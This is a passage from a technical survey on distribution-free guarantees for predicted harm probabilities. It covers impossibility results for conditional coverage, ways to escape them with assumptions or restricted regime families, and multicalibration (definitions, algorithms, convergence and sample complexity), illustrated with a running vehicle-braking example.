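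Barber and colleagues then prove that no procedure does essentially better. Let $L_P(1-\alpha)$ be the shortest average length with which someone who knew the true distribution $P$ could reach a coverage of $1-\alpha$ on average. Their Theorem 2 states that if no state is an atom, any procedure that meets the requirement has

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{length of }\hat C\bigr]\;\ge\;\inf_{0\le c\le1}\;\frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\;L_P(1-c\alpha\delta).$$

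Setting $c=1$ gives the length of the trivial solution. Smaller values of $c$ describe procedures that use even wider sets but sometimes return the empty set. The fraction is never below $1-\alpha$, and $L_P(1-c\alpha\delta)$ is never below $L_P(1-\alpha\delta)$, so with $\alpha=0.05$ no procedure can have an average length more than 5 per cent below that of the best trivial solution.

The theorem rests on a lemma from Barber and colleagues. The requirement concerns only regimes, which depend on $x$, but the lemma shows that coverage must then also hold on every set of mass at least $\delta$ that depends on both $x$ and $Y$. If the risk is 0.01 in every state and $\delta=0.001$, the cases that end in harm form one such set, so any valid procedure must include harm in at least 95 per cent of them. Because the risk is the same in every state, the states in those cases are a random sample of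 all states. The procedure must therefore include harm in at least 95 per cent of all cases on average.

The proof of the lemma again constructs a second world, this time by drawing a very large pool of cases from the original world, fixing their outcomes, and taking all future cases from this pool. Each state in the pool has a single fixed outcome, so the harmful cases form a regime that depends on the state alone, and the requirement applies to it. If the pool holds many more than $n^2$ cases, a log of $n$ cases will rarely contain the same one twice, and the procedure cannot distinguish the second world from the original.

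### From coverage to probabilities

A world model gives a probability of harm, so it matters more whether data can yield an interval that contains $f^*(x)$ itself. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) requires only that, for every distribution, the interval contain $f^*(x)$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ on average over cases. This requirement is much weaker than coverage at every state, but it still rules out precise intervals.

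Barber's central lemma generalises the two-worlds argument. Let $Z$ be any random number between 0 and 1 whose average at each state is $f^*(x)$, drawn independently of the interval. The interval must contain $Z$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, because a world whose true risks were separate draws of $Z$ would produce the same logs. If $f^*$ is 0.01 everywhere, $Z$ could be 0.1 in a tenth of cases and zero in the rest. It could also be the outcome $Y$ itself, which gives the patchy world.

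From this lemma Barber derives a minimum length for the interval. When the true risk is the same number $t\le 1/2$ in every state and $\alpha<1/2$, the average length is at least

$$\frac{t}{2\alpha}\ \text{ if } \alpha\ge t,\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{\alpha}{2t}\ \text{ if } \alpha<t.$$

For a risk of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, the minimum is 0.1, ten times the risk. At 99 per cent confidence it is 0.5, and at 99.9 per cent it is 0.95, nearly the whole range of possible probabilities. The bound doesn't depend on the sample size. It applies even when the true risk is smooth, because the procedure must also be valid in worlds where the risk is patchy.

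The shortest valid interval at 95 per cent confidence runs from zero to an upper limit drawn at random between 0 and 0.2. In the patchy world, it contains the true risk in all the safe states and in none of the dangerous ones. The guarantee permits this because the interval may be wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the dangerous states make up only 1 per cent. For a guarantee to cover the dangerous states, the allowed error rate $\alpha$ must be smaller than their share of cases, and the interval then becomes too wide to use.

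Barber also constructs a procedure that pools cases with similar estimated risks, and shows that the average length of its intervals approaches the minimum as data accumulate, provided that the underlying learning method converges to $f^*$. A world model can therefore have learned the true risk almost perfectly while the best assumption-free interval around its prediction is still 0.1 wide. The model could even be right in every state, but the theorem implies that no one could certify this with data alone. A developer who wanted to give each prediction a margin of error that is valid 95 per cent of the time in any world would need a margin averaging at least 0.05 in a world where the risk is 0.01.

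*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proposes a definition that allows calibration at every state. The forecaster may use random numbers, and the PIT value must be uniformly distributed for every $x$ over the randomness of both the forecast and the outcome. For most prediction tasks, some randomised forecaster satisfies this trivially. For instance, to forecast the gap to the vehicle ahead, it could draw a number $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then put probability $r$ on a gap shorter than any plausible one and the rest on a gap longer than any plausible one. The PIT value is then always $r$, whatever the true gap, so it is uniform in every state. But the forecast probability of a collision is also $r$, which is unrelated to what is happening on the road.

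The unfocused forecaster of the previous section also satisfies this definition, since its PIT values are uniform for each $\mu$, even though all its forecasts are wrong. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* acknowledges this weakness and adds an objective that rewards sharp forecasts. It also notes that averaging over the random numbers destroys the property, and that finite data cannot verify individual calibration for a forecaster that doesn't randomise. A guarantee that depends on the forecaster's random numbers doesn't give a planner the risk of each action, which it needs to compare two actions.

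### Assumptions that escape the theorems

All these theorems depend on allowing worlds where the risk can differ arbitrarily between neighbouring states. Assuming that no such world occurs makes useful guarantees possible, but they fail if the assumption is false.

One such assumption is smoothness. If the risk cannot change by more than a known amount between similar states, outcomes in nearby cases are evidence about the risk in a given state. Lei and Wasserman construct prediction sets whose coverage approaches the target at every state as data accumulate, if the distribution of outcomes changes gradually with $x$ and meets some further regularity conditions. Convergence can be very slow when $x$ records many quantities. For nearest-neighbour predictions, Barber cites an average error of order $n^{-1/(2+d)}$ when $f^*$ is smooth in this sense and $x$ consists of $d$ numbers. Ignoring constants,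 a million cases give an error of about 0.03 when $d=2$ but 0.3 when $d=10$. Reaching 0.01 with $d=10$ would take $10^{24}$ cases.

Data cannot fully settle how smooth the risk is either. According to Barber's review of earlier work, a confidence interval at a fixed state that must stay valid when the true function is only as smooth as assumed cannot become narrower when the function is smoother. The developer has to justify the smoothness assumption by other means. In the braking example, the smoothness depends on what the sensors record. The risk jumps at the edge of an ice patch if $x$ contains the car's position but not the road surface, but it may change gradually if $x$ contains the measured friction.

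Known physics is a stronger assumption, but it reduces the error more. If engineers know the form of the relation between $x$ and the risk and only need to estimate $d$ constants, the typical error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. With ten constants and a million cases, this is about 0.003, a hundredth of the error from nearest neighbours. Vovk notes that useful prediction sets with coverage at every state exist under a standard linear model with normally distributed errors. World models with explicit physical equations, which rank higher on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, have an advantage here because their equations, if correct, can rule out patchy worlds that a log cannot.

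The theorems do not apply to states that recur, even without any such assumption. If a state has a positive probability, a procedure can use only the cases from that state, and Vovk notes that it can then give narrow predictions once it has enough of them. Repeated states also make it possible to tell the two worlds apart. In a patchy world, two cases from the same cell always have the same outcome, while in the uniform world they differ about 2 per cent of the time. A single pair with different outcomes rules out the patchy world, and in the uniform world there is about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such pair among 150 independent pairs. This approach suits systems with few distinct states, such as a machine with a handful of settings. In other systems, a developer can make states recur by rounding the sensor readings, but a check on the rounded states tests only the average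 risk in each group of states that were rounded together.

### Restricted families of regimes

The remaining option is to require coverage only on regimes from a chosen family. Multicalibration restricts the calibration of probabilities in the same way. The simplest family divides the states into a fixed number of non-overlapping groups, such as dry road and ice, and applies conformal prediction to each group separately. Lei and Wasserman call the result local validity. This guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution, because each group has positive probability and the log will eventually contain many cases from it.

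Vovk tested how much error rates vary between groups on a standard set of 4,601 emails, with a target of 5 per cent. Over eight random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction had an average error rate of 5.75 per cent overall, but 6.70 per cent for emails with few dollar signs and 2.86 per cent for the rest. The rate was 9.06 per cent for spam and 3.64 per cent for legitimate email. When Vovk treated spam and legitimate email as separate categories, the rates became 5.15 and 5.10 per cent. Vovk recommends at least about 100 cases in a typical category.

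Real regimes overlap, and a developer may want to include many of them. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a family of regimes by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A family shatters a collection of states if, for every subset of the collection, some regime in the family contains all the states in that subset and no others from the collection. The VC dimension is the size of the largest collection that the family shatters. For example, the regimes "speed above $s$", for all values of $s$, have dimension 1. Any such regime that contains the slower of two cars also contains the faster one, so the family cannot shatter a pair. Regimes defined by a threshold on a weighted sum of $d$ readings have dimension $d+1$.

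Barber and colleagues prove that if a family shatters almost every collection of $2n+2$ states, coverage on its regimes of mass at least $\delta$ is as demanding as coverage on all regimes of mass at least $\delta$. The number $2n+2$ comes from the pool argument. A pool of $n+1$ harmful and $n+1$ harmless cases is just large enough to supply a log and a new case without drawing any case twice, and a family that shatters the pool contains a regime that picks out exactly the harmful cases. This version of the theorem requires the guarantee to hold for all exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. For independent cases, which may repeat, Barber and colleagues prove the result only when the dimension is well above $n^2$.

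For less rich families, they adapt split conformal prediction. At each state, their method finds the interval width needed by every sufficiently common regime that contains it, and uses the largest. The coverage guarantee holds for any family, but the intervals may be too wide to be useful. They are close to the best of their kind when the VC dimension is well below $\delta n/\log^2 n$, where $n$ is now the number of held-out cases. With a million held-out cases and $\delta=0.01$, this limit is about 52, up to an unspecified constant. Regimes defined by thresholds on weighted sums of ten readings have VC dimension 11, so they could qualify. With $\delta=0.001$ the limit falls to about 5, and they probably would not. The impossibility result applies only once the VC dimension reaches about two million, so the theorems leave a very wide range of families undecided. The method may also be impractical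 to compute, because it has to search every regime that contains the state.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, put most of these requirements into one form. Let $m(x)$ be the miss rate at $x$, and let $w$ be a function that gives each state a weight of zero or more. The requirement is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(x)\,m(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[w(x)]}\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } w \text{ in a chosen class.}$$

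If $w$ is 1 inside a regime and 0 outside, this is coverage on that regime. If the class contains all measurable weights, it is coverage at every state, which is impossible to achieve usefully. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes weight functions as a partial way around this impossibility, but the class has to be limited. According to Lee and Ren, a method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès gives an exact guarantee when the weights are combinations of finitely many fixed functions, which includes any finite list of overlapping regimes. For richer classes, such as all weights that vary smoothly, its guarantee is approximate.

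Lee and Ren's own method can use a much broader class of weights, such as one centred on each possible state, but it controls a kind of average of the miss rates, not each one. For $k=2$, this is the root mean square, which penalises large miss rates more than an ordinary average does. The guarantee is exact for finite samples and needs no assumption about the distribution. In simulations and on abalone data, the method also controlled the miss rates at individual states well. However, a root mean square of 5 per cent permits a miss rate of 50 per cent in up to 1 per cent of neighbourhoods, and ice accounts for 1 per cent of cases in the braking example.

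## Multicalibration: calibration on many overlapping regimes at once

If the regimes don't overlap, calibrating a model on each of them needs no new method. For dry road and ice, a developer can split the log by road surface and then, within each part, replace each predicted probability of harm with the observed frequency of harm among the cases that received it. Each case is in only one part, so correcting the predictions for icy cases doesn't change those for dry ones.

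### Why separate calibration fails when regimes overlap

Suppose the developer also cares about driving at night, and the risk on ice, which still averages 0.208, depends on the time of day.

| Situation | Cases | Violations | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, day | 79,500 | 636 | 0.008 |
| Dry road, night | 19,500 | 156 | 0.008 |
| Ice, day | 500 | 54 | 0.108 |
| Ice, night | 500 | 154 | 0.308 |

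Calibrating on ice alone gives a prediction of 0.208 for every icy case, and calibrating on night alone gives 0.0155 (310/20,000) for every case at night. An icy night belongs to both regimes, so the developer has two predictions for it, and the true rate is higher than either.

Making the corrections one after the other doesn't work either. Suppose the model already predicts 0.208 on ice and 0.008 on dry road. Its predictions at night then average 0.013, which is 0.0025 too low. Raising every night prediction by 0.0025 fixes the night average but lifts the ice average to 0.20925, which is too high.

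The developer could instead calibrate each of the four cells in the table separately. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* notes that $k$ regimes divide the cases into at most $2^k$ cells, and that predicting the observed frequency in each cell works well when $k$ is small and fixed. But 20 regimes can produce 1,048,576 cells, so a log of a million cases would average less than one case per cell. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, adds that there may be too many regimes to list, for example if they include every group of patients that a small decision tree can define.

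### The definition

Multicalibration requires calibration on each regime in the family, but not on each cell. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness. In its example, a lender gives every member of a disadvantaged group the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability may be right on average for the group, but the lender refuses the members who would repay along with the rest. If a simple rule can identify those members, multicalibration requires the lender to predict accurately for them too.

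Their definition has a tolerance $\alpha$. A model is $\alpha$-calibrated on a regime $R$ if one can set aside at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases in $R$ so that, among the remaining cases $R'$,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f^*(x)\mid x\in R',\,f(x)=v]-v\,\bigr|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every prediction } v.$$

The model is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if this holds for every regime in the family. The definition sets some cases aside because some level sets are too small to check. The theorems also assume that every regime has at least a minimum mass $\gamma$. Nobody observes $f^*$, but its average over a set of cases is the expected frequency of harm there, so outcomes are enough to test the condition on large sets.

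The tolerance applies to the average error within each level set, however small that set's share of all cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose this form because weighting each level set's error by its share of all cases would let a model spread its predictions over many values, each with too few cases for its weighted error to exceed the tolerance.

Recent work on how much data multicalibration needs uses a single number instead. Let $g(X)$ be 1 for cases in a regime and 0 for all others. The multicalibration error is

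$$\mathrm{MC}(f)=\max_{g}\;\sum_v\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

For each regime, this formula adds up the absolute errors on the level sets within it, each weighted by its share of all cases, and then takes the largest total across regimes. Errors on different level sets cannot cancel, because the absolute values come before the sum. If the family contains only the regime of all cases, the formula gives the ordinary expected calibration error. The error is mass-weighted, since the total for a regime of mass $\gamma$ is $\gamma$ times the expected calibration error within that regime.

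According to *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024), if a model is multicalibrated, the outcomes on a level set with prediction $v$ look like flips of a single biased coin to anyone who can sort the cases only by the regimes in the family. The true risk may still vary within the level set. For instance, if the family is {all, ice, night}, a multicalibrated model may average over cases with and without another car cutting in.

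### Regimes that a simple rule can identify

Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find some set of cases in which harm was more frequent than predicted. The model may have overlooked something about these cases, or the excess may have arisen by chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues deal with this ambiguity by counting only sets that someone could have picked out efficiently from the recorded information, which they call computationally identifiable. Formally, a small circuit (a short fixed sequence of logical operations) must be able to compute from $x$ whether the case belongs to the set.

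One family of regimes consists of all conjunctions of four attributes, such as "ice, night, downhill and faster than 60 km/h". With 50 yes-or-no attributes, this family contains about 3.7 million regimes, many of them overlapping. Splitting the cases by all 50 attributes at once would give about $10^{15}$ cells. A family of simple rules usually leaves out a random set of states, because such a set usually has no description much shorter than a list of its members.

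This restriction makes multicalibration achievable even where calibration at every state is not. In the patchy world of the previous section, no simple rule picks out the dangerous states, and the rate of harm in any large, simply defined regime is close to 0.01. A constant prediction of 0.01 is wrong in every state of that world, but it is very nearly multicalibrated.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If circuits of size $s$ can compute membership in every regime in the family, then some $\alpha$-multicalibrated predictor has a circuit of size $O(s/(\alpha^4\gamma))$. This bound does not depend on the complexity of $f^*$ or the number of regimes.

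### Multiaccuracy and the error on icy nights

Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement. It asks only that the average prediction match the average outcome on every regime:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,(Y-f(X))]\,\bigr|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in the family.}$$

Casacuberta and colleagues point out that complexity theorists studied the same condition in 2009. They used it to show that a simple function can imitate an arbitrarily complex one so well that no test in a given family can distinguish them. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) applies the condition to existing models. Its method corrects a model by querying it and using a small set of labelled cases, without access to the model's internals. The method assumes that the important groups are well represented among those cases.

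Multiaccuracy can fail in the same way as calibration on average. For example, a braking model might predict 0.208 on ice, about 0.01056 on dry roads at night and about 0.00737 on dry roads by day.

| Regime | Cases | Predicted violations | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ice | 1,000 | 208 | 208 |
| Night | 20,000 | 310 | 310 |

The model is exactly multiaccurate on {all, ice, night}, but it predicts 104 violations on icy nights when 154 occur. It also predicts 50 too many on dry nights, so the total for all nights is still correct.

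Ordinary regression produces almost the same model. Gopalan and colleagues note that minimising squared error over weighted sums of regime indicators gives multiaccuracy. With indicators for ice and night and a constant term, the least-squares predictions are 0.210 on icy nights, 0.206 on icy days, 0.0105 on dry nights and 0.0074 on dry days. A weighted sum must add the same amount for night whatever the surface, and dry nights are so common that they keep this amount close to zero.

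A more flexible model doesn't always have less bias within subgroups. In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), random forests often had a lower squared error than a linear model but could have larger subgroup biases. The linear model's subgroup biases grew when Ye and Li left the group indicators out of the fit.

Multicalibration detects the error on icy nights because it checks each regime separately within each level set. The level set with prediction 0.208 contains 500 night cases, and their violation frequency is 0.308. The dry nights can't offset this gap because they received a different prediction. The developer doesn't need to list "icy nights" as a regime, since the model's predictions already separate ice from dry road.

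In this example, only the true rates satisfy exact multicalibration on {all, ice, night}. In a level set with prediction $v$, the frequency of harm must be $v$ among all cases and among any icy cases, so it must also be $v$ among any dry cases. A level set with dry cases therefore has $v=0.008$ and can't contain icy cases, whose rates are all higher. If a level set contains only icy cases and some are at night, the night cases must have a rate of $v$, so $v=0.308$. It can't also contain day cases, because they would pull the average below $0.308$. The only remaining level set is icy days, with $v=0.108$.

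### What a mass-weighted tolerance lets through

Real requirements allow some error, and when errors are weighted by mass, even a small tolerance can permit a large error in a small regime. The multiaccurate model is wrong by 0.1 on icy nights, but these cases have a mass of 0.005, so they contribute 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005. The opposite error on dry nights contributes another 0.0005, which brings the total for night to 0.001. The total for all cases is also 0.001, from the errors on dry nights and dry days, and the total for ice is zero. The multicalibration error is therefore 0.001. A developer with a tolerance of 0.001 would accept this model, although it understates the risk on icy nights by about a third.

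A model that predicts 0.108 on all icy roads and 0.008 on all dry ones would be even worse, but it would still pass. The true rate on icy nights is almost three times its prediction, but the error contributes 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001 to each of the three regimes, which is within the tolerance.

Adding icy nights to the family wouldn't change either verdict, because their mass-weighted errors would still be 0.0005 and 0.001. To keep the error at or below 0.01 on a regime of mass 0.005, the developer must instead reduce the mass-weighted tolerance to 0.00005, and estimating such small errors takes far more data.

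The original definition sets its tolerance relative to the size of each level set. This makes it stricter here, but the multiaccurate model can still pass. Icy nights make up 2.5 per cent of all night cases, so if $\alpha$ is 0.025 or more, the definition allows the auditor to set all of them aside, and the model passes. For any smaller $\alpha$, it fails. In this case, adding icy nights to the family does help, because the model then fails for any $\alpha$ below 0.1.

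### Low-degree and swap multicalibration

Gopalan and colleagues define a series of conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration by weighting each error by a function $w$ of the prediction:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,w(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))]\,\bigr|\le\alpha.$$

If $w$ is always 1, this is multiaccuracy. If $w$ can be the indicator of any narrow interval of predictions, it is essentially full multicalibration. Degree-$k$ multicalibration takes $w$ to be each power of $f$ from $f^0$ to $f^{k-1}$, so degree 2 adds one condition to multiaccuracy, with $w(f)=f$.

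This extra condition prevents overconfidence. If it holds exactly, then $\mathbb{E}[gf^2]=\mathbb{E}[gff^*]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[gf^2]=\mathbb{E}[gff^*]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[gf^2]\;\mathbb{E}[g(f^*)^2]},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[gf^2]\le\mathbb{E}[g(f^*)^2].$$

The averages of $f$ and $f^*$ on the regime also match, so the predictions vary no more within the regime than the true probabilities do. This rules out an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, in which everyone in a group has a true probability of 0.5 but the model predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. The model is multiaccurate on the group because its average prediction is right, but it gives different predictions to people with the same true probability.

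The degree-2 condition also detects the error in the multiaccurate braking model, but the measured error is small. For the night regime, the weighted error is 0.0005 × (0.208 − 0.01056), or about 0.0001, a fifth of the error measured by full multicalibration on icy nights. The weight is the prediction itself, which is small when harm is rare. Gopalan and colleagues show that low-degree conditions take less data to learn than full multicalibration at the same tolerance, especially when there are more than two possible outcomes. Rare harms need a smaller tolerance, which may cancel some of that advantage.

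Swap multicalibration is stronger than the ordinary kind. It allows a different regime for each predicted value, which moves the maximum inside the sum:

$$\sum_v\;\max_g\;\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

For the multiaccurate braking model, the worst regime at the prediction 0.208 is night, with an error of 0.0005. The worst error at each of the other two predictions is also 0.0005, so the swap error is 0.0015. At a tolerance of 0.001, the model fails the swap version but passes the ordinary one. The ordinary error is smaller because no single regime has errors on all three level sets.

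Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, show that swap multicalibration is equivalent to a demanding form of loss minimisation. An adversary sees the model's level sets and picks the best function from a given class for each one, and the model's overall loss must be nearly as low as the loss from using all these choices together. They also show that the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues already achieves swap multicalibration. According to Okoroafor, they also prove that rounding an ordinary multicalibrated model's predictions to a coarser grid makes them swap multicalibrated, with a larger error.

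### Learning by repeated correction

That algorithm can start from a constant prediction of 0.5 or from an existing world model. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Divide the range of predictions into intervals of width $\lambda$.
2. For each regime and each interval, collect the cases that belong to both. Skip the combination if it contains less than a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of the regime.
3. Compare the average prediction in the combination with the frequency of harm.
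4. If the gap is too large, add it to every prediction in the combination, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat until no combination has a large gap. Then replace the predictions in each interval with their average.

If the algorithm starts from the multiaccurate braking model, with narrow intervals and a very small tolerance, it could first find the gap at night among cases with prediction 0.208 and raise the prediction on icy nights to 0.308. Only icy days would then remain at 0.208, and a check on ice would lower their prediction to 0.108. Two small corrections would bring both dry-road predictions to 0.008, so the algorithm would reach $f^*$ in four corrections.

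The same scheme gives multiaccuracy if the algorithm compares averages over whole regimes instead of over the cases in each regime whose predictions fall in a given interval. The developer then knows in advance every average that the algorithm might compute from the data. In multicalibration, each correction changes the level sets, so the choice of later averages depends on earlier results, and the algorithm may start to fit chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk with a method from differential privacy, the study of how to analyze a data set while revealing little about any one record. The algorithm submits its current average as a guess and receives a new number only if the guess is clearly wrong.

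### Why the corrections come to an end

Correcting the predictions for night can disturb their calibration on ice, so it isn't obvious that the process stops. The proof that it does uses the expected squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, $D(f)=\mathbb{E}[(f-f^*)^2]$.

Let $A$ be the set of cases that the algorithm is about to correct, let $\mu$ be its mass, and let $b=\mathbb{E}[f^*-f\mid A]$ be the average amount by which the predictions there are too low. Adding $b$ to each prediction in $A$ lowers the distance by

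$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\{(f-f^*)^2-(f+b-f^*)^2\}\mathbf{1}_A\bigr]=\mu\bigl(2b\,\mathbb{E}[f^*-f\mid A]-b^2\bigr)=\mu b^2.$$

Clipping a prediction to $[0,1]$ never moves it further from $f^*$, which lies in that interval. Every correction therefore lowers $D$, even if it worsens calibration on another regime.

The algorithm corrects only gaps larger than $\alpha$, in sets with a mass of at least $\alpha\lambda\gamma$, so each correction lowers $D$ by at least $\alpha^3\lambda\gamma$. With a starting prediction of 0.5, $D$ is at most 1/4, and it can never fall below zero. The number of corrections is therefore at most

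$$\frac{1}{4\,\alpha^3\lambda\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, this worst-case limit is 250,000. The algorithm starts closer to the end if the initial model is good. The multiaccurate braking model starts with $D\approx 0.0001016$, and the corrections on icy nights and icy days each reduce $D$ by 0.00005.

In practice, the algorithm estimates $b$ from outcomes. If the estimate is $b+\eta$, the same calculation gives a reduction of $\mu(b^2-\eta^2)$, so a correction improves the model as long as the sampling error $\eta$ is smaller than the bias $b$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the estimates accurate enough for this to hold, and their limit has the same form with a different constant.

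The proof also shows why a multicalibrated predictor can be small. Each correction adds one instruction, such as "if the case is at night and the current prediction is near 0.208, add 0.1". The predictor's size therefore depends on the number of corrections and on how much computation it takes to test whether a case belongs to a regime.

### Finding the regime to correct

Checking every regime in turn is slow when there are millions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues replace this search with a standard learning problem. The algorithm takes one interval of predictions at a time and first makes sure that the interval as a whole is calibrated. It then labels each case in the interval with half its error, $(Y-f)/2$, and every other case with zero. If the model is miscalibrated on some regime within the interval, membership in that regime correlates with the labels.

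A weak agnostic learner is a procedure that finds such correlations. If some regime's indicator, written as +1 inside and −1 outside, has a correlation of at least $\rho$ with the labels, the learner must return a function $h$ whose correlation with them is at least $\tau$, a smaller number. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the family has to explain the labels well, and "weak" means that $h$ may be only slightly better than chance. For the braking model at the prediction 0.208, the indicator for night has a correlation of only 0.0005 with the labels because ice is rare, so the learner must be able to detect correlations that small.

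The function $h$ need not be the indicator of any regime. Suppose $h$ takes values between −1 and 1, and the average of $h\,(f^*-f)$ over all cases, counting those outside the interval as zero, is at least $\tau$. Adding $\tau h$ to the predictions in the interval then lowers $D$ by at least $2\tau^2-\tau^2=\tau^2$. So the number of corrections is again limited, although the algorithm may never identify the regime that caused the problem.

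Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that any efficient method for learning multicalibrated predictors yields an efficient weak agnostic learner. If a regime correlates with labels between −1 and 1, a predictor of those labels that is calibrated on the regime must reflect their average there, so the sign of its predictions also correlates with the labels. No general method can therefore avoid the search, which can be very hard for rich families of regimes.

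Practical multicalibration algorithms often fit a simple model to the predictor's current errors. Ye and Li describe a general procedure in which a model such as a regression tree or ridge regression supplies candidate corrections, and a separate validation set determines which one to apply and when to stop. They prove that the predictor is multicalibrated when the procedure stops. They also show that, in the limit, the guarantee extends to combinations of the corrections, which can form a much richer class of functions than the one searched.

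### The effect on accuracy

Since each exact correction brings the predictions closer to $f^*$, multicalibration need not make a model less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a stronger result by adding the old model's level sets to the family of regimes. Let $h$ now be the old model and $f$ the new one, and suppose that $f$ is exactly calibrated on each level set of $h$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-f^*)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(h-f)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(f-f^*)^2].$$

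On the cases where the old model predicts $v$ and the new model predicts $u$, the old model's squared distance from the truth, $f^*$, is the average of $((v-u)+(u-f^*))^2$. When this square is expanded, the cross term $2(v-u)(u-f^*)$ averages to zero because $f^*$ averages $u$ on these cases. The new model's squared distance from the truth is therefore smaller by exactly the squared distance between the two models, so a large change in the predictions is also a large improvement.

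With a tolerance $\alpha$, some multicalibrated predictor is guaranteed to have an expected squared distance from $f^*$ less than $6\alpha$ above that of the best model in any chosen set. This excess may be small for common outcomes, but the bound is very weak for rare harms. With $\alpha=0.01$, the permitted excess is 0.06. In the braking example, a model that predicted a 25 per cent risk everywhere would have a squared distance of only about 0.058. The accuracy guarantee is useful here only when $\alpha$ is far smaller.

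Multicalibration also helps with losses other than squared error. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold describe earlier work showing that multicalibrated predictors are omnipredictors, which means that for any convex loss meeting some technical conditions, a simple transformation of the predictions does nearly as well as the best function in the class that defines the regimes. The transformation needs no further data, so a developer could train one braking model and decide later how heavily to penalise underestimating the risk relative to overestimating it.

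Ye and Li report that calibration trades off against predictive accuracy on finite data, and that stopping early helps to control this trade-off. One possible reason, based on the formula $\mu(b^2-\eta^2)$, is that the first corrections remove large biases, but as the remaining biases shrink, the sampling error can exceed them, and further corrections then move the predictions away from $f^*$. This happens sooner in small regimes, where there are few cases for estimating $b$.

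## How much data and computation learning and checking require

The number of cases a developer needs rises steeply as the tolerated multicalibration error falls. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable value of $\mathrm{MC}(f)$, the mass-weighted error defined in the previous section. Marginal calibration alone needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases, or 10,000 for $\varepsilon=0.01$, because a model that always predicts the observed frequency of harm in a log of $n$ independent cases is typically wrong by no more than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration, or a million for the same tolerance. The result covers families whose size may grow as any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$.

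These rates, like the others below, omit constants and logarithmic factors. They are minimax rates, meaning they describe the best method on the worst combination of regimes and true risks. A particular model in a particular world may need far fewer cases.

The third power comes from the number of different predictions. If a model chooses among $K$ evenly spaced predictions, rounding to this grid adds an error of up to about $1/K$. Each level set holds about $n/K$ cases, so its observed frequency of harm is off by about $\sqrt{K/n}$. The two errors are equal when $K=n^{1/3}$, where both are $n^{-1/3}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this means 100 different predictions with about 10,000 cases for each. The constant model doesn't need these extra cases because it has a single level set, whose average is the right prediction.

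Earlier guarantees required many more cases. When its guarantee is converted to the same error measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ cases, or $10^{14}$ for a tolerance of 0.01. Methods from 2022 and 2023 reduced this to about $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

### Why no method can do better

The lower bound comes from a problem in which a multicalibrated model has to learn the true risk almost everywhere. For example, suppose a car's speed falls into one of 100 equally common bands, and the risk of a violation rises with speed in steps of about 0.01. The true risk in each band is slightly above or slightly below its step, but we don't know which. Finding out which for one band takes on the order of $1/0.01^2=10{,}000$ cases from that band, so finding out for all 100 takes about a million.

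Requiring a small multicalibration error on regimes such as "speed below $s$" rules out models that are marginally calibrated but miss the pattern. Since the risk rises with speed, any prediction $v$ is too high in all bands below some speed and too low in all bands above it. In the regime below that speed, the errors at $v$ therefore all have the same sign and cannot cancel. A model with a small multicalibration error on all such regimes must then be close enough to the true risk on average for the pattern to be recovered from its predictions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that the number of regimes can be much smaller than the number of bands, because combinations of a few well-chosen regimes can approximate every speed threshold.

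To complete the proof, let $m$ be the number of bands, which is about $1/\varepsilon$. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with $m$, but each case provides only about $1/m^2$ units of information about which pattern is true. Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably one possibility can be identified among many, then implies that the number of cases, $n$, must be of order $m\cdot m^2=m^3$. The true risk in this construction is simple, since it depends on one reading and rises with it. However, the regimes are designed to make learning hard, and regimes such as ice and night may require far fewer cases.

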